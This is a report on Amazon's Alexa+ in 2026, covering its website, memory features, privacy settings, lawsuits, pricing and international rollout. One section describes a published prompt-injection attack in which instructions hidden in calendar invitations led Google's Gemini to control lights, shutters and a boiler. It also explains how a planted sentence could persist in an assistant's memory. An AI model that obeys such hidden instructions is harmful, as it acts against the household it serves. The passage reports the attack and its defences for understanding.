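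Alexa+ must find the dates in the letter and work out what each one is for. A smaller, purpose-built model may do this part, as with the homework deadline in Luu Tran's talk. The language model then needs commands from the calendar expert and the reminders expert. It writes two calendar entries and a reminder set for the evening of Monday 19 January. To date the reminder correctly, it must connect "the form" with the deadline on the 20th rather than with the trip.

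The parent can check the result immediately by clicking the calendar icon. There should be dots under the 20th and 23rd, and each entry opens to show its time, place and notes. The parent can also use a drop-down menu to add the trip to a shared family calendar. The reminder is in a separate list, where the parent can change its time or assign it to someone else.

The Echo Show in the kitchen gives the reminder on Monday evening and shows the trip among the day's events on Friday morning, so nobody has to open the laptop again.

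The riskiest part is reading the dates. If the letter said only "next Friday", Alexa+ would have to work out the date itself, and it had already made that kind of mistake with Tuohy's restaurant booking. On the site, the parent could spot a wrong date in the calendar and fix it. Some requests are less risky. When the Consumer Reports reviewer, who was testing Alexa+ rather than the site, asked for an event on the first and third Tuesdays of every month, Alexa+ scheduled it correctly.

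### Why Amazon wanted a website

A smart speaker works well for requests that take a few seconds, but poorly for a week's menu, because the listener has to remember 21 meals or ask to hear them again. On a screen, people can skim a long answer, copy part of it, and change one line without repeating the rest. Material for longer tasks, such as a PDF or a link, is often already on the computer. However, people type three to four times more slowly than they speak, according to research cited in *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (DeVries, Okosi and colleagues, 2026).

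Amazon also needed people to do more with Alexa. In August 2025, more than ten years after the first Echo, owners still used the speakers mainly to play music, according to data from Consumer Intelligence Research Partners, a market research firm. Eadicicco cites this finding in *Amazon's big plan to beat ChatGPT*, a CNN report from CES, and suggests that a browser version could bring Alexa into work and holiday planning, tasks that helped make ChatGPT popular. Earlier in 2025, the same firm had found that people used the speakers mainly for music and basic questions, GeekWire reported.

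YouGov has percentages, also from August 2025, but they cover all digital assistants, including Apple's Siri and Google Assistant. Among Americans, 59% used an assistant to check the weather, 51% to play music and 40% to set timers or alarms. Fewer used one to control a smart home (19%), shop (14%) or start something in another company's service (9%). Of the people who didn't use an assistant, 42% said they saw no need for one.

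Many of the people in these surveys probably still had the original Alexa or another older assistant, so the results are weak evidence of how people use Alexa+. They do show the habits Amazon had to change. A customer who has thought of Alexa as a radio and kitchen timer for years is unlikely to start using the same speaker to plan a holiday. Someone looking at an empty text box with "Plan" written underneath may be more likely to try. However, the GeekWire reviewer's attachment to other chatbots suggests that many people wouldn't visit the site.

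### The site against ChatGPT

Sean Captain gave the same requests to Alexa.com and ChatGPT in tests that Volvoikar reported three days after the launch. The two were about equally good at working with text. Both wrote detailed summaries about Philip of Macedon, the father of Alexander the Great, using well-chosen sources, and both summarised an interview transcript well. Both also produced a reasonable cartoon of a woman working in a café. Alexa+ made its picture wide and could not be made to redo it as a square, while ChatGPT started with a square and came close to the wide format when asked.

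The differences were larger for shopping and travel. When Captain asked about electric radiators, ChatGPT linked to shops including Walmart, Target and eBay, but not Amazon. Alexa+ recommended only products sold on Amazon and, when asked, confirmed that it couldn't search other shops. Buyers could place the order without leaving the chat, which is convenient for someone who has already decided to buy from Amazon, but the restriction to Amazon is a serious drawback for anyone comparing prices.

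Alexa+ and ChatGPT both gave useful advice for a trip to Istanbul. When asked for flights, ChatGPT showed current offers through an Expedia app. Alexa+ could only suggest places to look, such as Google Flights, although Amazon had promoted it as the assistant that gets things done.

Captain used only a handful of prompts, too few to rank the two products overall. The limits he found in shopping and flights are more informative than the differences in style, because they come from the services each assistant can access and would affect other users too.

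BGR also noted that the site had no mode for longer reasoning, which ChatGPT and Gemini already offered. Although Alexa began as a voice assistant, the Tom's Guide reviewer found no way to talk to the site through the computer's microphone, and hoped Amazon would add voice input for people who have difficulty typing. The site also couldn't play music, the feature Echo owners wanted most.

Rausch told Tom's Guide that Amazon had never thought "we have to do everything everywhere" and was starting with the functions customers used first. He said it was fine to send people to the place where a job was easiest. That meant the phone for editing routines, because practised users like to drag the steps around by touch, "which you just can't do in a browser". Web pages can support dragging, so the limit reflects Amazon's priorities more than the technology. His stronger argument was that customers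 now create most routines by voice. He said his wife had made many without knowing they were called routines.

### Touch and speech for deaf users

A text box may help people whose speech Alexa has trouble recognizing. DeVries and colleagues compared speech with a touchscreen on an Echo Show, though they did not test Alexa.com. Their 20 participants, aged 20 to 75, were deaf, deaf-blind or hard of hearing. All of them either used spoken English every day or were interested in speaking to a voice assistant.

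Each participant did ten tasks in each of three ways, and the researchers varied the order. In one, participants spoke directly to the Echo. In another, they spoke to a webcam, and a trained researcher in a separate room repeated their commands in clearer English. The researcher stood in for commercial software that does the same job but needs hours of training with each user.

The third way was a tablet with a grid of buttons. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, suggested up to eight options at a time, based on the participant's earlier commands and the devices in the room. A participant might press "Set", then "Set a timer", then a length of time. Participants could also type. The tablet then spoke the finished command to the Echo in a synthetic voice. The Echo did not respond to "Alexa" in that voice, so the researchers played a recording of a person saying the word.

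Participants rated each method on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with scores from 0 to 100:

| Method | Average usability score | Share who found it easiest |
|---|---|---|
| Own speech | 59.6 | 35% |
| Speech repeated by a researcher | 62.5 | 20% |
| Touchscreen | 63.5 | 45% |

The differences between the scores were not statistically significant. With only 20 people and widely varying ratings, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

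The Echo's accuracy also varied widely between participants, which the averages don't show. It made no recognition errors with half of them, some of whom were astonished that it understood them. It got every word wrong with two others, who often could not get past the wake word. Participants it misheard more often tended to give speech a lower usability score (a correlation of −0.51).

Participants also complained about the touchscreen, citing a wait of around two seconds after each choice and options that changed places. More than half responded negatively when asked about touch as an alternative to speech, and many wanted to keep their hands free, for example while cooking.

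Alexa.com would avoid some of these problems because users type requests in their own words, without relying on a speech recogniser or a changing set of buttons. They still need free hands and a screen. Typing would probably be a large improvement for the two participants whose speech the Echo never recognised, but would offer little advantage on short commands to those whose speech the Echo recognised perfectly.

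## The plan for a better memory, and the privacy questions it raised

### What Panay and Rausch told CNN

At CES, Panos Panay and Daniel Rausch told CNN's Lisa Eadicicco that they wanted Alexa+ to stand out from other chatbots by remembering things about people as a close friend or relative would. Panay said Amazon wanted to make better use of what it can learn from its own devices and services, which he called context, rather than race to build the most advanced model. Starting a coffee maker with Alexa is "not what changes the world", he said, though tens of millions of people want to do it.

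Panay gave two examples from his own life. He once told Alexa that he needed a new harness for his dog, and by the time he got back from their walk, his Echo Show had a selection ready. Another time, when his family couldn't agree on a restaurant, he asked Alexa for the top five places they had wanted to try the last time they were looking. Alexa pointed out which ones they had already been to, suggested similar ones and offered to book a table.

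Panay said both had already happened, so by his account Alexa+ could do them in at least one home by January 2026. The harness example took little memory, because Alexa only had to remember one request from one moment to the next, while the restaurant request took much more.

Rausch also said Amazon would concentrate in 2026 on making Alexa useful outside the home and would add features to Echo Frames, its smart glasses, but he gave no details. In 2025 Amazon had bought Bee, which makes a wristband that records the wearer's conversations and turns them into summaries and reminders. After Eadicicco wore one for a day, it produced a to-do list from her recordings, her iPhone reminders and her location. Rausch called Bee "a good set of signs" of what Amazon was planning for 2026 and said Amazon would combine such abilities with Alexa.

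Bee could already draft an email or create a calendar invitation after the wearer mentioned needing one, according to Amazon (2026). Bee also reported trends in how wearers felt and changes in their relationships. If Amazon gave Alexa the same material, Alexa's memory would cover conversations not addressed to it, including those with people who don't own an Amazon device.

Amazon had tried something similar before. In 2020 it launched the Halo, a wristband that could record its wearer's conversations and analyse the emotional tone of their voice. Senator Amy Klobuchar and others raised privacy concerns about it. Amazon discontinued the Halo in 2023.

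A month before CES, Panay had described a further goal to Fortune. If a household ordered groceries often enough, Alexa would learn the pattern and could eventually order ahead of time.

### How a chat assistant remembers

A language model's internal numbers are set in training and normally stay the same for every user, regardless of their conversations, until the company releases a new version. The model can use something from last week only if the surrounding software includes it in the text sent with today's request. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and longer input takes more time and money to process. An assistant's memory is therefore mostly software that chooses which text to include.

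Within a single chat, the software sends the model the earlier messages with each new one. Once the chat ends or outgrows the model's context window, the model loses the older messages unless the software has saved them.

Many assistants also keep a profile of short facts, such as "has two children" or "likes Thai food". Users ask the assistant to remember some of these, and a model picks out others from conversations because they are likely to be useful later. The facts are short enough to include in every request, but they often omit who said them, when, and how seriously.

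For more detail, the software can search old chats and copy the relevant passages into the new request. A common method turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. In a toy version with two numbers, the first measures how much a passage concerns eating out and the second how much it concerns pets. A chat about restaurants might be (0.9, 0.1), a chat about dog food (0.2, 0.9) and the new question (0.8, 0.2). A standard measure of similarity, the cosine, treats each list as an arrow. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results, and divides by the product of the two arrows' lengths. The question scores 0.99 against the restaurant chat and 0.45 against the dog food chat, so the software retrieves the restaurant chat.

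That score only measures how similar the subjects are. An old chat can score highly even if it was mistaken, belonged to someone else or is now out of date, so the software also needs dates and names.

Finally, the assistant can look things up in linked accounts, such as a calendar, an email inbox or a list of past orders. The information is then as current as the account, but the assistant still has to interpret it.

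Amazon's help pages describe what Alexa+ remembers rather than how its engineers built the memory. Applied to Panay's restaurant request, the usual methods would work roughly like this:

1. The model receives Panay's question with its standing instructions and any recent conversation. The family's earlier search took place in a different chat, so the five names are missing.
2. The software adds facts from the profile, perhaps the family's home town and favourite cuisines. These will help with new suggestions but can't supply the names.
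3. The software searches past chats for restaurants. Several evenings may match, so it has to use the dates to find "the last time". If the family talked about eight places and never ranked them, the model has to guess which five were the favourites.
4. To work out where the family has already eaten, the software looks for bookings, calendar entries, emailed confirmations or remarks in other chats. Eadicicco's report doesn't identify which of these Alexa used. A booking is imperfect evidence, since the family may have cancelled, and a meal without a booking may leave no trace.
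5. The model compares the two lists, calls the restaurant search for similar places, and offers to book one.

Amazon demonstrated a simpler version of Panay's request in Tokyo in October 2026. Mai Maruyama, who runs the Echo business at Amazon Japan, asked for a table for four at her favourite restaurant without naming it, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a Japanese report on the event. Alexa+ began checking for a table at "Alexa Sushi", a name that suggests the restaurant was made up for the demonstration. Her request needs only one saved fact, whereas Panay's needs a dated conversation and a record of visits.

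### What Amazon delivered in 2026

The original Alexa could already save notes on request through Remember This, a feature it gained in the US in 2018, according to Digital Trends. Alexa+ has a feature with the same name, which lets users save as many notes as they like and search them with questions such as "What did I ask you to remember last week?" To correct a note, they ask about it and then give the new information. Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+* uses a son's shoe size as an example.

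Alexa+ can also use details that nobody told it to save. If a user mentions liking Thai food, Alexa may later consider that when recommending restaurants, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+*, however, says Alexa can remember details of past conversations "when specifically asked". It also promises that a user who wanted Adele's "Hello" and got Lionel Richie's should have to correct Alexa only once. Perhaps Alexa applies saved preferences automatically but needs a prompt to use old chats. Amazon doesn't explain the difference, and users can't easily predict what Alexa will bring up.

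The largest documented change came on 13 May 2026, when Amazon began releasing Alexa for Shopping in its US store. It replaced Rufus, a shopping chatbot that more than 300 million customers used in 2025, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* describes the result as one assistant with "shared memory". What people tell an Echo now affects what they see in the store, and what they browse and buy there affects Alexa's answers elsewhere.

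In one of Amazon's examples, a parent and daughter discuss science fair ideas with an Echo and settle on a homemade volcano. The next day the parent asks the shopping app for supplies for "my science fair project that we talked about", and the app suggests materials for the volcano. In another, a customer uses Alexa+ to research detergent for a Bosch dishwasher. When the dishwasher later breaks and the customer types in the error code, the assistant already has the make and offers advice for it.

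Customers can ask Alexa for Shopping what it knows about them and update details such as family members, pets and dietary needs. They can also schedule it to add pet food or paper towels to their cart each month, then review the cart and pay. That is close to the grocery service Panay described to Fortune, except that the customer sets the schedule and makes the final decision. (A separate option buys a chosen item automatically when it reaches a set price.)

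In July, Bonnett (2026) reported in *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* that Alexa+ had "contextual memory", a new feature for current subscribers that let it use personal details and preferences from conversations held days or even weeks earlier. Amazon had promised much of this in January, when it announced that previous chats and preferences would carry over to Alexa.com. It repeated the promise when the site opened to Early Access users in Germany in November, according to Hüber in *Alexa+ im Browser*. Amazon therefore delivered memory across its own devices and its store. None of these accounts gives a figure for how often Alexa+ remembers correctly.

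### When a memory is wrong

A wrong memory can affect every later conversation that uses it, not just the one in which the mistake was made. Suppose the customer in Amazon's dishwasher example had been buying detergent for a parent's Bosch and owned another brand. The assistant could reasonably but wrongly conclude from the shopping question that the customer owned a Bosch, save that as a memory, and later explain the wrong machine's error code.

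Other memories are true when saved but become outdated. In another of Amazon's examples, a user tells an Echo that a nephew's fifth birthday is on 29 July, and the shopping app later suggests gifts for that age. If the software saves the sentence without the year, it may suggest gifts for a five-year-old again the following summer. A child's saved shoe size can be wrong within months. Missing a new food allergy is more serious, because a family may rely on Alexa+ to plan a week of meals without checking every ingredient.

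Alexa's memory is especially prone to mix-ups because several people share an Echo. Amazon's shopping assistant keeps context for the logged-in profile, but anyone using a supported device on the account can access Remember This notes. In Automated's podcast interview *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026), Rausch said the dog walker at his parents' house could now control the smart home by speaking naturally. Presumably, a dog walker in such a house could also ask Alexa for any family holiday dates it remembers.

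Alexa can tell people apart using voice ID, a model of each person's voice. It makes mistakes, and Amazon warns that Alexa may not always recognise a child. When this happens on a device that isn't set up for children, the child doesn't get the children's version of Alexa, and the parental controls don't apply. If Alexa made a similar mistake with memory, it could apply one person's preferences to another, or read out something private to the wrong person.

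An assistant can also fail to find a memory it still has, as Alexa+ did with the apple pie recipe in the Consumer Reports review.

### How well assistants remember in tests

Researchers measure long-term memory by giving an assistant a long history of chats and then asking about it. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 such questions. Depending on the question, the assistant must find a single detail, combine information from several chats, reason about dates, notice that a fact has changed, or admit that the user never mentioned something. The answers are spread through made-up conversations on many other subjects.

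In a smaller manual trial, commercial chat assistants answered only 30% to 70% of questions correctly, even though their chat histories were shorter than those in the main test. In the main test, models given the full standard history of about 115,000 tokens scored 30% to 60% lower than when they were given only the relevant chats. A context window large enough to hold the whole history therefore didn't solve the problem, because the models could still miss or misuse the sentence they needed.

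*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) focuses on people whose preferences change. It uses more than 180 simulated user histories, each with up to 60 conversations, to test whether models can choose the reply that suits the person at that point. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0, chose correctly only about half the time.

Neither team tested Alexa+, and newer models have replaced the ones they used, so these figures are a poor guide to how often assistants fail at the end of 2026. The types of question are still useful. Panay's request combined at least three of the hard types, because Alexa had to find a detail, work out which occasion was the most recent and check it against other records. One success in an executive's home is weak evidence of how often such requests work.

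### Instructions hidden in a file or invitation

Text written by another person sometimes causes the assistant to store a bad memory or take a wrong action. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a document as one stream of text, and it can wrongly treat a sentence in the document as an instruction. Someone who wants to misuse the assistant can hide such a sentence in an email, web page or calendar invitation, where the user may never see it.

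In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that this can affect a home. They sent calendar invitations containing hidden instructions to an account linked to Google's Gemini. When the user later asked Gemini about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation and could be led to operate the lights, window shutters and boiler. The researchers told Google before publishing, and Google added protections.

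They did not test Alexa+, so their results don't show that the attack would work on it. But Alexa+ also reads emails, documents and links from outside the home, and it can unlock doors. Memory could make an attack last longer, since an assistant that saves a planted sentence as a fact about the user may act on it weeks after the user has deleted the file it came from. The usual defences are to treat outside text as untrusted and to ask for confirmation, or a PIN, before doing anything risky.

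### What Amazon holds, and what users can delete

Amazon may store recordings and transcripts of what people say to Alexa, along with typed requests, uploaded files, notes, shopping searches, purchases and records of what Alexa did. If users link an email account, the company stores content from their messages, such as contacts and upcoming events. Amazon can also receive smart-home information when nobody has spoken to Alexa, for example when someone adjusts a thermostat by hand.

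Echo devices with cameras send Amazon data about events, such as a person coming near or facing the screen. They also send pictures or video for features such as video calls and Live View, which lets people check on their home from the app. The devices display an indicator while sending these images. Live View is on by default on some models. Users can turn off the camera, and a button on the device cuts power to the microphones.

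Most of the settings are in the privacy section of the Alexa app and on a matching web page. The table summarises Amazon's FAQs and its instructions for notes, Amazon's *Manage Remember This with Alexa+*:

| Information | What users can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings | Delete them, have Amazon delete them after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save any | Systems that Amazon has already trained on them |
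| Transcripts and typed requests | Delete them, or have Amazon delete them after 3 or 18 months | Preferences, product searches and records of Alexa's actions |
| Uploaded files | Delete each one | Extracted text, descriptions of images and summaries |
| Remember This notes | Archive one or all of them | Amazon's instructions cover archiving, not permanent deletion |
| History of other companies' smart-home devices | Delete it all, or have Amazon delete it after 3 or 18 months | Device names and types; with automatic deletion, also general patterns of use |

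Even when a user chooses not to save recordings, Alexa sends each one to Amazon, which deletes it after processing the request. Amazon keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in that chat. The setting also turns off Voice ID, one of the tools that keep family members' information separate.

Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete what Alexa learned from it. If a user once mentioned liking Thai food, Amazon may keep that preference after the transcript is gone. Someone who deletes an uploaded medical letter by following Amazon's *Review or Delete Attachments Uploaded to Alexa+* may leave a summary behind. Amazon has practical reasons to keep some information, since a reminder would be useless if it vanished with the request that created it. But people who delete a conversation to make Alexa forget something could easily assume that it has. For the shopping assistant, Amazon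 advises customers not to share sensitive information with Alexa if they don't want the company to use it.

Deletion also takes time, and Amazon may keep using the information to personalise answers until it finishes. Owners of the original Alexa could turn on a setting and then say "Delete everything I said today". But according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, Alexa+ users can't delete their history by voice, so they have to find the right menu.

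Amazon may share relevant details with outside companies too. If a user asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, Alexa+ might pass the skill details from earlier conversations about beaches and snorkelling gear. Skill developers don't receive the voice recordings. Amazon also uses conversations to train its models, and employees or contractors review what the company calls "an extremely small sample". A setting lets users manage how Amazon uses their voice recordings to improve its services.

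### Recordings sent to the cloud

Before Alexa+, owners of a few Echo models in the US could have the device turn their speech into text and send only the text to Amazon. The company ended this option on 28 March 2025, just as Alexa+ began reaching customers, saying that its generative AI features relied on processing in the cloud. Amazon switched people who had used the option to the setting that deletes recordings after processing, according to the notice it sent them.

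Some Echo devices can carry out simple commands, such as turning on a light, while the internet is down. When the connection returns, the device sends the recording of the request to Amazon, so the feature improves reliability more than privacy.

Echo devices also record by mistake in a "false wake", when they respond to another sound as if it were the wake word, such as the name "Alex" or a voice on television. Amazon's servers check the recording again and stop processing it if they don't find the wake word. Joining Alexa+ adds another way to record someone by accident because it turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices, which lets users continue without repeating "Alexa". Amazon acknowledges that the device may then treat a remark to someone else in the room as a request. Users can turn the mode off.

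According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), an Alexa device decides whether it has heard its wake word about 2.4 million times a month and is wrongly triggered roughly once in every million decisions. That is about 2.4 false wakes a month, which fits the plaintiffs' evidence of one to three per device. A home with four Echos might therefore have four to twelve a month. The system is very accurate per decision, but the same evidence suggests hundreds of millions of false wakes since 2014.

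### Settlements and lawsuits

In May 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and failed to delete all the transcripts when parents asked. Amazon denied breaking the law. On the same day, its subsidiary Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million over charges that it had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. Amazon now deletes children's profiles after 18 months of inactivity unless the parents opt out.

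The March 2026 court order came in Garner v. Amazon, a 2021 lawsuit over accidental recordings. In July 2025, Judge Robert Lasnik allowed people who registered Alexa devices to sue as a nationwide class, according to Biometric Update's *Alexa, sue Amazon*. On 31 March 2026, he dismissed their consumer protection claims. He found that Amazon had disclosed both that false wakes happen and that it keeps recordings. For the purposes of the ruling, he assumed that Amazon had sometimes failed to delete recordings on request and had misled people by keeping transcripts. But none of the named plaintiffs claimed to have tried to delete anything, and they offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading.

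Amazon won that part of the case, but the court did not decide whether Amazon's deletion system worked. Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* reports that the users asked the judge in April to restore their claims and that Amazon opposed the request in May.

People who live with an Alexa device but never registered one had more success. Judge Lasnik let some of them continue with claims under federal wiretap law and the laws of Florida and Maryland, according to Courthouse News' *Amazon wins partial dismissal in Alexa wiretapping class action*. Amazon argued that false wakes are unintentional and that these people could not reasonably expect Alexa not to pick up their conversations, but Lasnik left both questions to a jury. He was less sympathetic to a man whose wife had set up the device, because there was ample evidence that he had authorised her to do so for the household.

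In a separate case about voice ID, Wilcosky v. Amazon, the plaintiffs accuse Amazon of creating voiceprints of people in Illinois without the written notice and consent that the state's biometric privacy law requires. Amazon denies this. In November 2025, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed on behalf of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since 27 June 2014. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* puts the group at 1.2 million Alexa users. In March 2026, an appeals court refused to hear Amazon's challenge.

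The law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. At $1,000 each, 1.2 million people would receive $1.2 billion, although no court has found Amazon liable and any settlement could be much smaller. *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025), updated in October, reports that talks failed in February and that the two sides arranged to try again on 29 October.

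The case also shows a problem with shared memory. To keep one person's memories from another person, Alexa has to recognise who is speaking, and doing that by voice requires Amazon to store biometric information.

### Panay's answer on privacy

Eadicicco asked Panay about privacy and about the suspicion that Alexa+ was another way to get people to buy things on Amazon. He replied that Amazon gives customers choices, such as how long it keeps recordings and transcripts. He added that people sometimes change their minds about privacy, and that "the narrative changes quickly" if customers love a product and it improves their lives.

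Customers do have the choices he mentioned. In the podcast interview, Rausch likewise stressed that people can see everything Alexa heard, delete it and control its use in training. NBC Palm Springs' *Amazon Looks to Boost Alexa With Smarter Memory to Compete With ChatGPT*, a shorter version of the CNN report, goes further and describes personalisation as optional. Panay's example doesn't support that, because a time limit on transcripts doesn't stop Alexa from learning preferences, and Amazon may keep those preferences after the transcripts are gone. Customers can no longer choose to keep speech processing at home.

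Some evidence supports Panay's other claim. Amazon reported in January that tens of millions of people had Alexa+, and that they were having twice as many conversations with it and making three times as many purchases as before. People who were deeply worried about privacy would probably not have talked to it more. But the figures leave out anyone who avoided Alexa+, and people may use a product often without knowing what it stores. The Garner plaintiffs had Alexa in their homes for years but could not show that they had read Amazon's disclosures.

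The rise in purchases gives Amazon a financial reason to remember more, though it doesn't prove that the company designed the memory mainly to sell things. The link with the store in May made that suspicion harder to dismiss. A customer who has already bought a harness through Alexa may think this is a fair exchange. The customer's guests and children benefit less, and the account holder controls the retention settings.

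## Prices, free access and new countries, February to November 2026

On 4 February 2026, a month after opening Alexa.com to everyone in Early Access, Amazon released Alexa+ to all customers in the United States and ended the trial there. People who had never owned an Echo could now use the website too, but only in a limited version unless they paid.

### Three ways to get Alexa+

Prime members and their households have unlimited use of Alexa+ on Echo devices, on Alexa.com and in the app at no extra cost. People without Prime can buy the same service for $19.99 a month, the price Amazon had announced a year earlier, or use a free chat on the website and in the app. Amazon (2026) recommends the free chat for quick answers, planning and research.

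The free chat works only in text. According to Amazon's *Activate and Set Up Alexa+*, there was at first no free version on Echo speakers, Fire TV or Fire tablets, so someone without Prime could type to Alexa+ on a laptop but still had the original Alexa on those devices. Amazon is less clear about which tasks the free chat leaves out. It reserves "the full set of capabilities" for the other two tiers, but also promises that customers can shop, book reservations and coordinate family calendars "no matter how" they get Alexa+.

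Amazon also limits how much people can use the free chat but doesn't publish the limit, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted in February. Users therefore can't tell beforehand whether a long session, such as planning a week of meals with several rounds of changes, will stay within the limit.

Amazon added a second free version in August. On the 19th, all US owners of compatible Fire TV devices began to receive Alexa+ automatically, with or without Prime, according to Android Authority's *Amazon is giving Fire TV owners Alexa Plus for free* (2026). They can ask for "a top-rated thriller", narrow the results with "something newer", and control lights and locks. Amazon says routines, some other home automation and Alexa+ on an Echo still require Prime or the subscription. Someone without either might therefore have Alexa+ on their television and the original Alexa on their speaker.

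On 1 September, Amazon edited its February announcement "to better describe" the tiers. The original list, which survives in Chain Store Age's *Amazon offers next-gen Alexa model as Prime perk, puts in wide release*, called the paid version "Alexa+: Unlimited". Prime members could have thought this was better than the version included with Prime. Amazon renamed it "Alexa+ subscription (without Prime)". It also labelled the free chat "no Prime required" and said it is open to all customers. The prices did not change, and Amazon still did not publish the usage limit. The edited list also left out the free Fire TV version, introduced two weeks earlier.

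The edit misled at least one news outlet. Retail Dive (2026) reported that Amazon had announced free Alexa+ for all Prime members that Tuesday, but the company had announced it almost seven months earlier.

### Prime costs less than Alexa+ alone

In the US, Prime costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The comparison with the separate subscription looks like this:

| Way of paying | Cost for one month | Cost for 12 months |
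|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ alone | $19.99 | $239.88 |
| Prime, paid monthly | $14.99 | $179.88 |
| Prime, paid yearly | – | $139.00 |

Over a year, someone who subscribes to Alexa+ alone pays about $60 more than a monthly Prime member and about $101 more than a yearly one, and gets no free delivery or films. Seven months of Alexa+ alone ($139.93) cost slightly more than a year of Prime. Someone who wants Alexa+ for only one month would still save $5 by joining Prime and then cancelling.

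Amazon probably set the subscription price to make Prime look like a bargain, since members get something that costs other people $240 a year. It can hardly expect many people to subscribe at that price. This is an inference from the prices, but PPC Land also interprets them as a way to make Prime more valuable rather than as a separate source of income.

Amazon's results for the second quarter of 2026 offer some evidence that Alexa+ leads people to join Prime. Retail Dive reports that people who had tried Alexa+ signed up for Prime at a rate nearly 25% higher than other shoppers. If 4 in every 100 other shoppers joined, for example, nearly 5 in every 100 who had tried Alexa+ would have. This doesn't prove that Alexa+ persuaded them, because people who try it may already be more interested in Amazon. Revenue from subscriptions, including Prime, rose 12% from a year earlier, or roughly $1.5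 billion, to $13.7 billion, but that includes growth unrelated to Alexa.

Crediting Alexa+ with new Prime members risks double counting, as did downstream impact, the internal estimate that once made cheap Echo speakers look worthwhile. The case for crediting Alexa+ is somewhat stronger, because people without Prime must join Prime or subscribe to Alexa+ to use it on an Echo, whereas the original Alexa required no membership.

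### Purchases and advertisements

Shopping is the second likely source of income. Amazon had already reported a rise in purchases through Alexa+, and at the Tokyo launch in October it demonstrated how a conversation can lead to a sale. Mai Maruyama of Amazon Japan asked Alexa+ about sights in Shizuoka, checked for free weekends in July, and decided to prepare for a mountain walk. She asked what she would need, then asked for rainwear recommendations and told Alexa+ to put the second jacket in her cart, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*.

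Amazon had limited ads on the original Alexa because they annoyed people, and as of February 2026 it had not explained how paid placements would work in Alexa+, according to PPC Land. By June it was selling at least two kinds of paid placement, both for the Echo Show.

In the first form, someone asks Alexa+ for something to watch and gets sponsored films or series along with the answer. The viewer can then rent a film or subscribe to a channel by voice or touch. On 17 June, Amazon made these placements available to advertisers through its self-service system, according to Amazon Ads' *Self Service Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+* (2026).

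Six days later Amazon introduced what it calls agentic ads, which let customers complete a purchase by talking to the ad. Charlotte Maines, the vice president in charge of content and advertising for Alexa, described the appeal as going "from curiosity to a completed purchase in a single conversation". If an ad for a Jill Scott concert appears on the screen, the user can ask about prices and choose seats, and Alexa+ books them through the user's Ticketmaster account. The first advertisers also included the pizza chain Papa Johns. In an example from Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026), Alexa offers a large pepperoni pizza based on the customer's favourite toppings from past conversations.

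Amazon also has an advertising reason to remember what people say, as the pizza example shows. A household that tells Alexa its favourite toppings to get help with dinner may later get an advertisement based on them.

Amazon sold $68.6 billion of advertising across all its businesses in 2025, so even a small increase from Alexa could be worth more than the $19.99 subscriptions. But the company has given no figure for ads on Alexa+, and the evidence doesn't show whether Prime, shopping and advertising together cover the cost of running the language models. The evidence does suggest that Amazon expects to earn more from what people buy than from charging for the assistant.

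### Which countries have it

By the end of October 2026, Amazon had brought Alexa+ to 13 countries. Most began with a free Early Access period, and the website came later:

| Country | Alexa+ first available | Alexa.com opened | General release | Monthly price without Prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | March 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 4 February 2026 | $19.99 |
| Canada | November 2025 | By 11 June 2026 | 11 June 2026 | C$27.99 |
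| Mexico | By 4 February 2026 | – | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 19 March 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Still in Early Access on 20 July | £19.99 |
| Italy | April 2026 | 10 November 2026 | Still in Early Access on 10 November | – |
| Germany | 7 May 2026 | 10 November 2026 | Still in Early Access on 10 November | €22.99 |
| India, Spain, Austria, Brazil, France, Australia | Between 19 March and 29 October 2026 | – | – | – |
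| Japan | 29 October 2026 | – | Early Access only at launch | ¥3,000 |

Dashes mark dates and prices missing from Amazon's announcements and the press reports used for the table. The date range for the six countries that share a row is based on two lists of markets. Retail Systems' *Amazon brings upgraded Alexa voice assistant to the UK* lists only the US, Canada and Mexico as already having Alexa+ when it reached the UK on 19 March. Amazon then named all six countries as existing markets when it launched Alexa+ in Japan. Amazon plans to add more than ten countries in 2027.

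The trial opened in Mexico no later than the date given, since Thurrott's *Alexa+ is Now Generally Available in the US* mentions that it was already open there and in Canada. The UK website date comes from Wilmot's *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK* (2026).

After Alexa+ arrived, British customers waited four months for the website, German customers six and Italian customers about seven. The delay may have mattered less in the UK than elsewhere, because Amazon says more than half of households there already have a device with Alexa. Punto Informatico's *Alexa+ arriva nel browser in Italia, è online su alexa.com* describes a test on the site's first day in Italy in which even very small files never finished uploading, though the reviewer expected the fault to be temporary.

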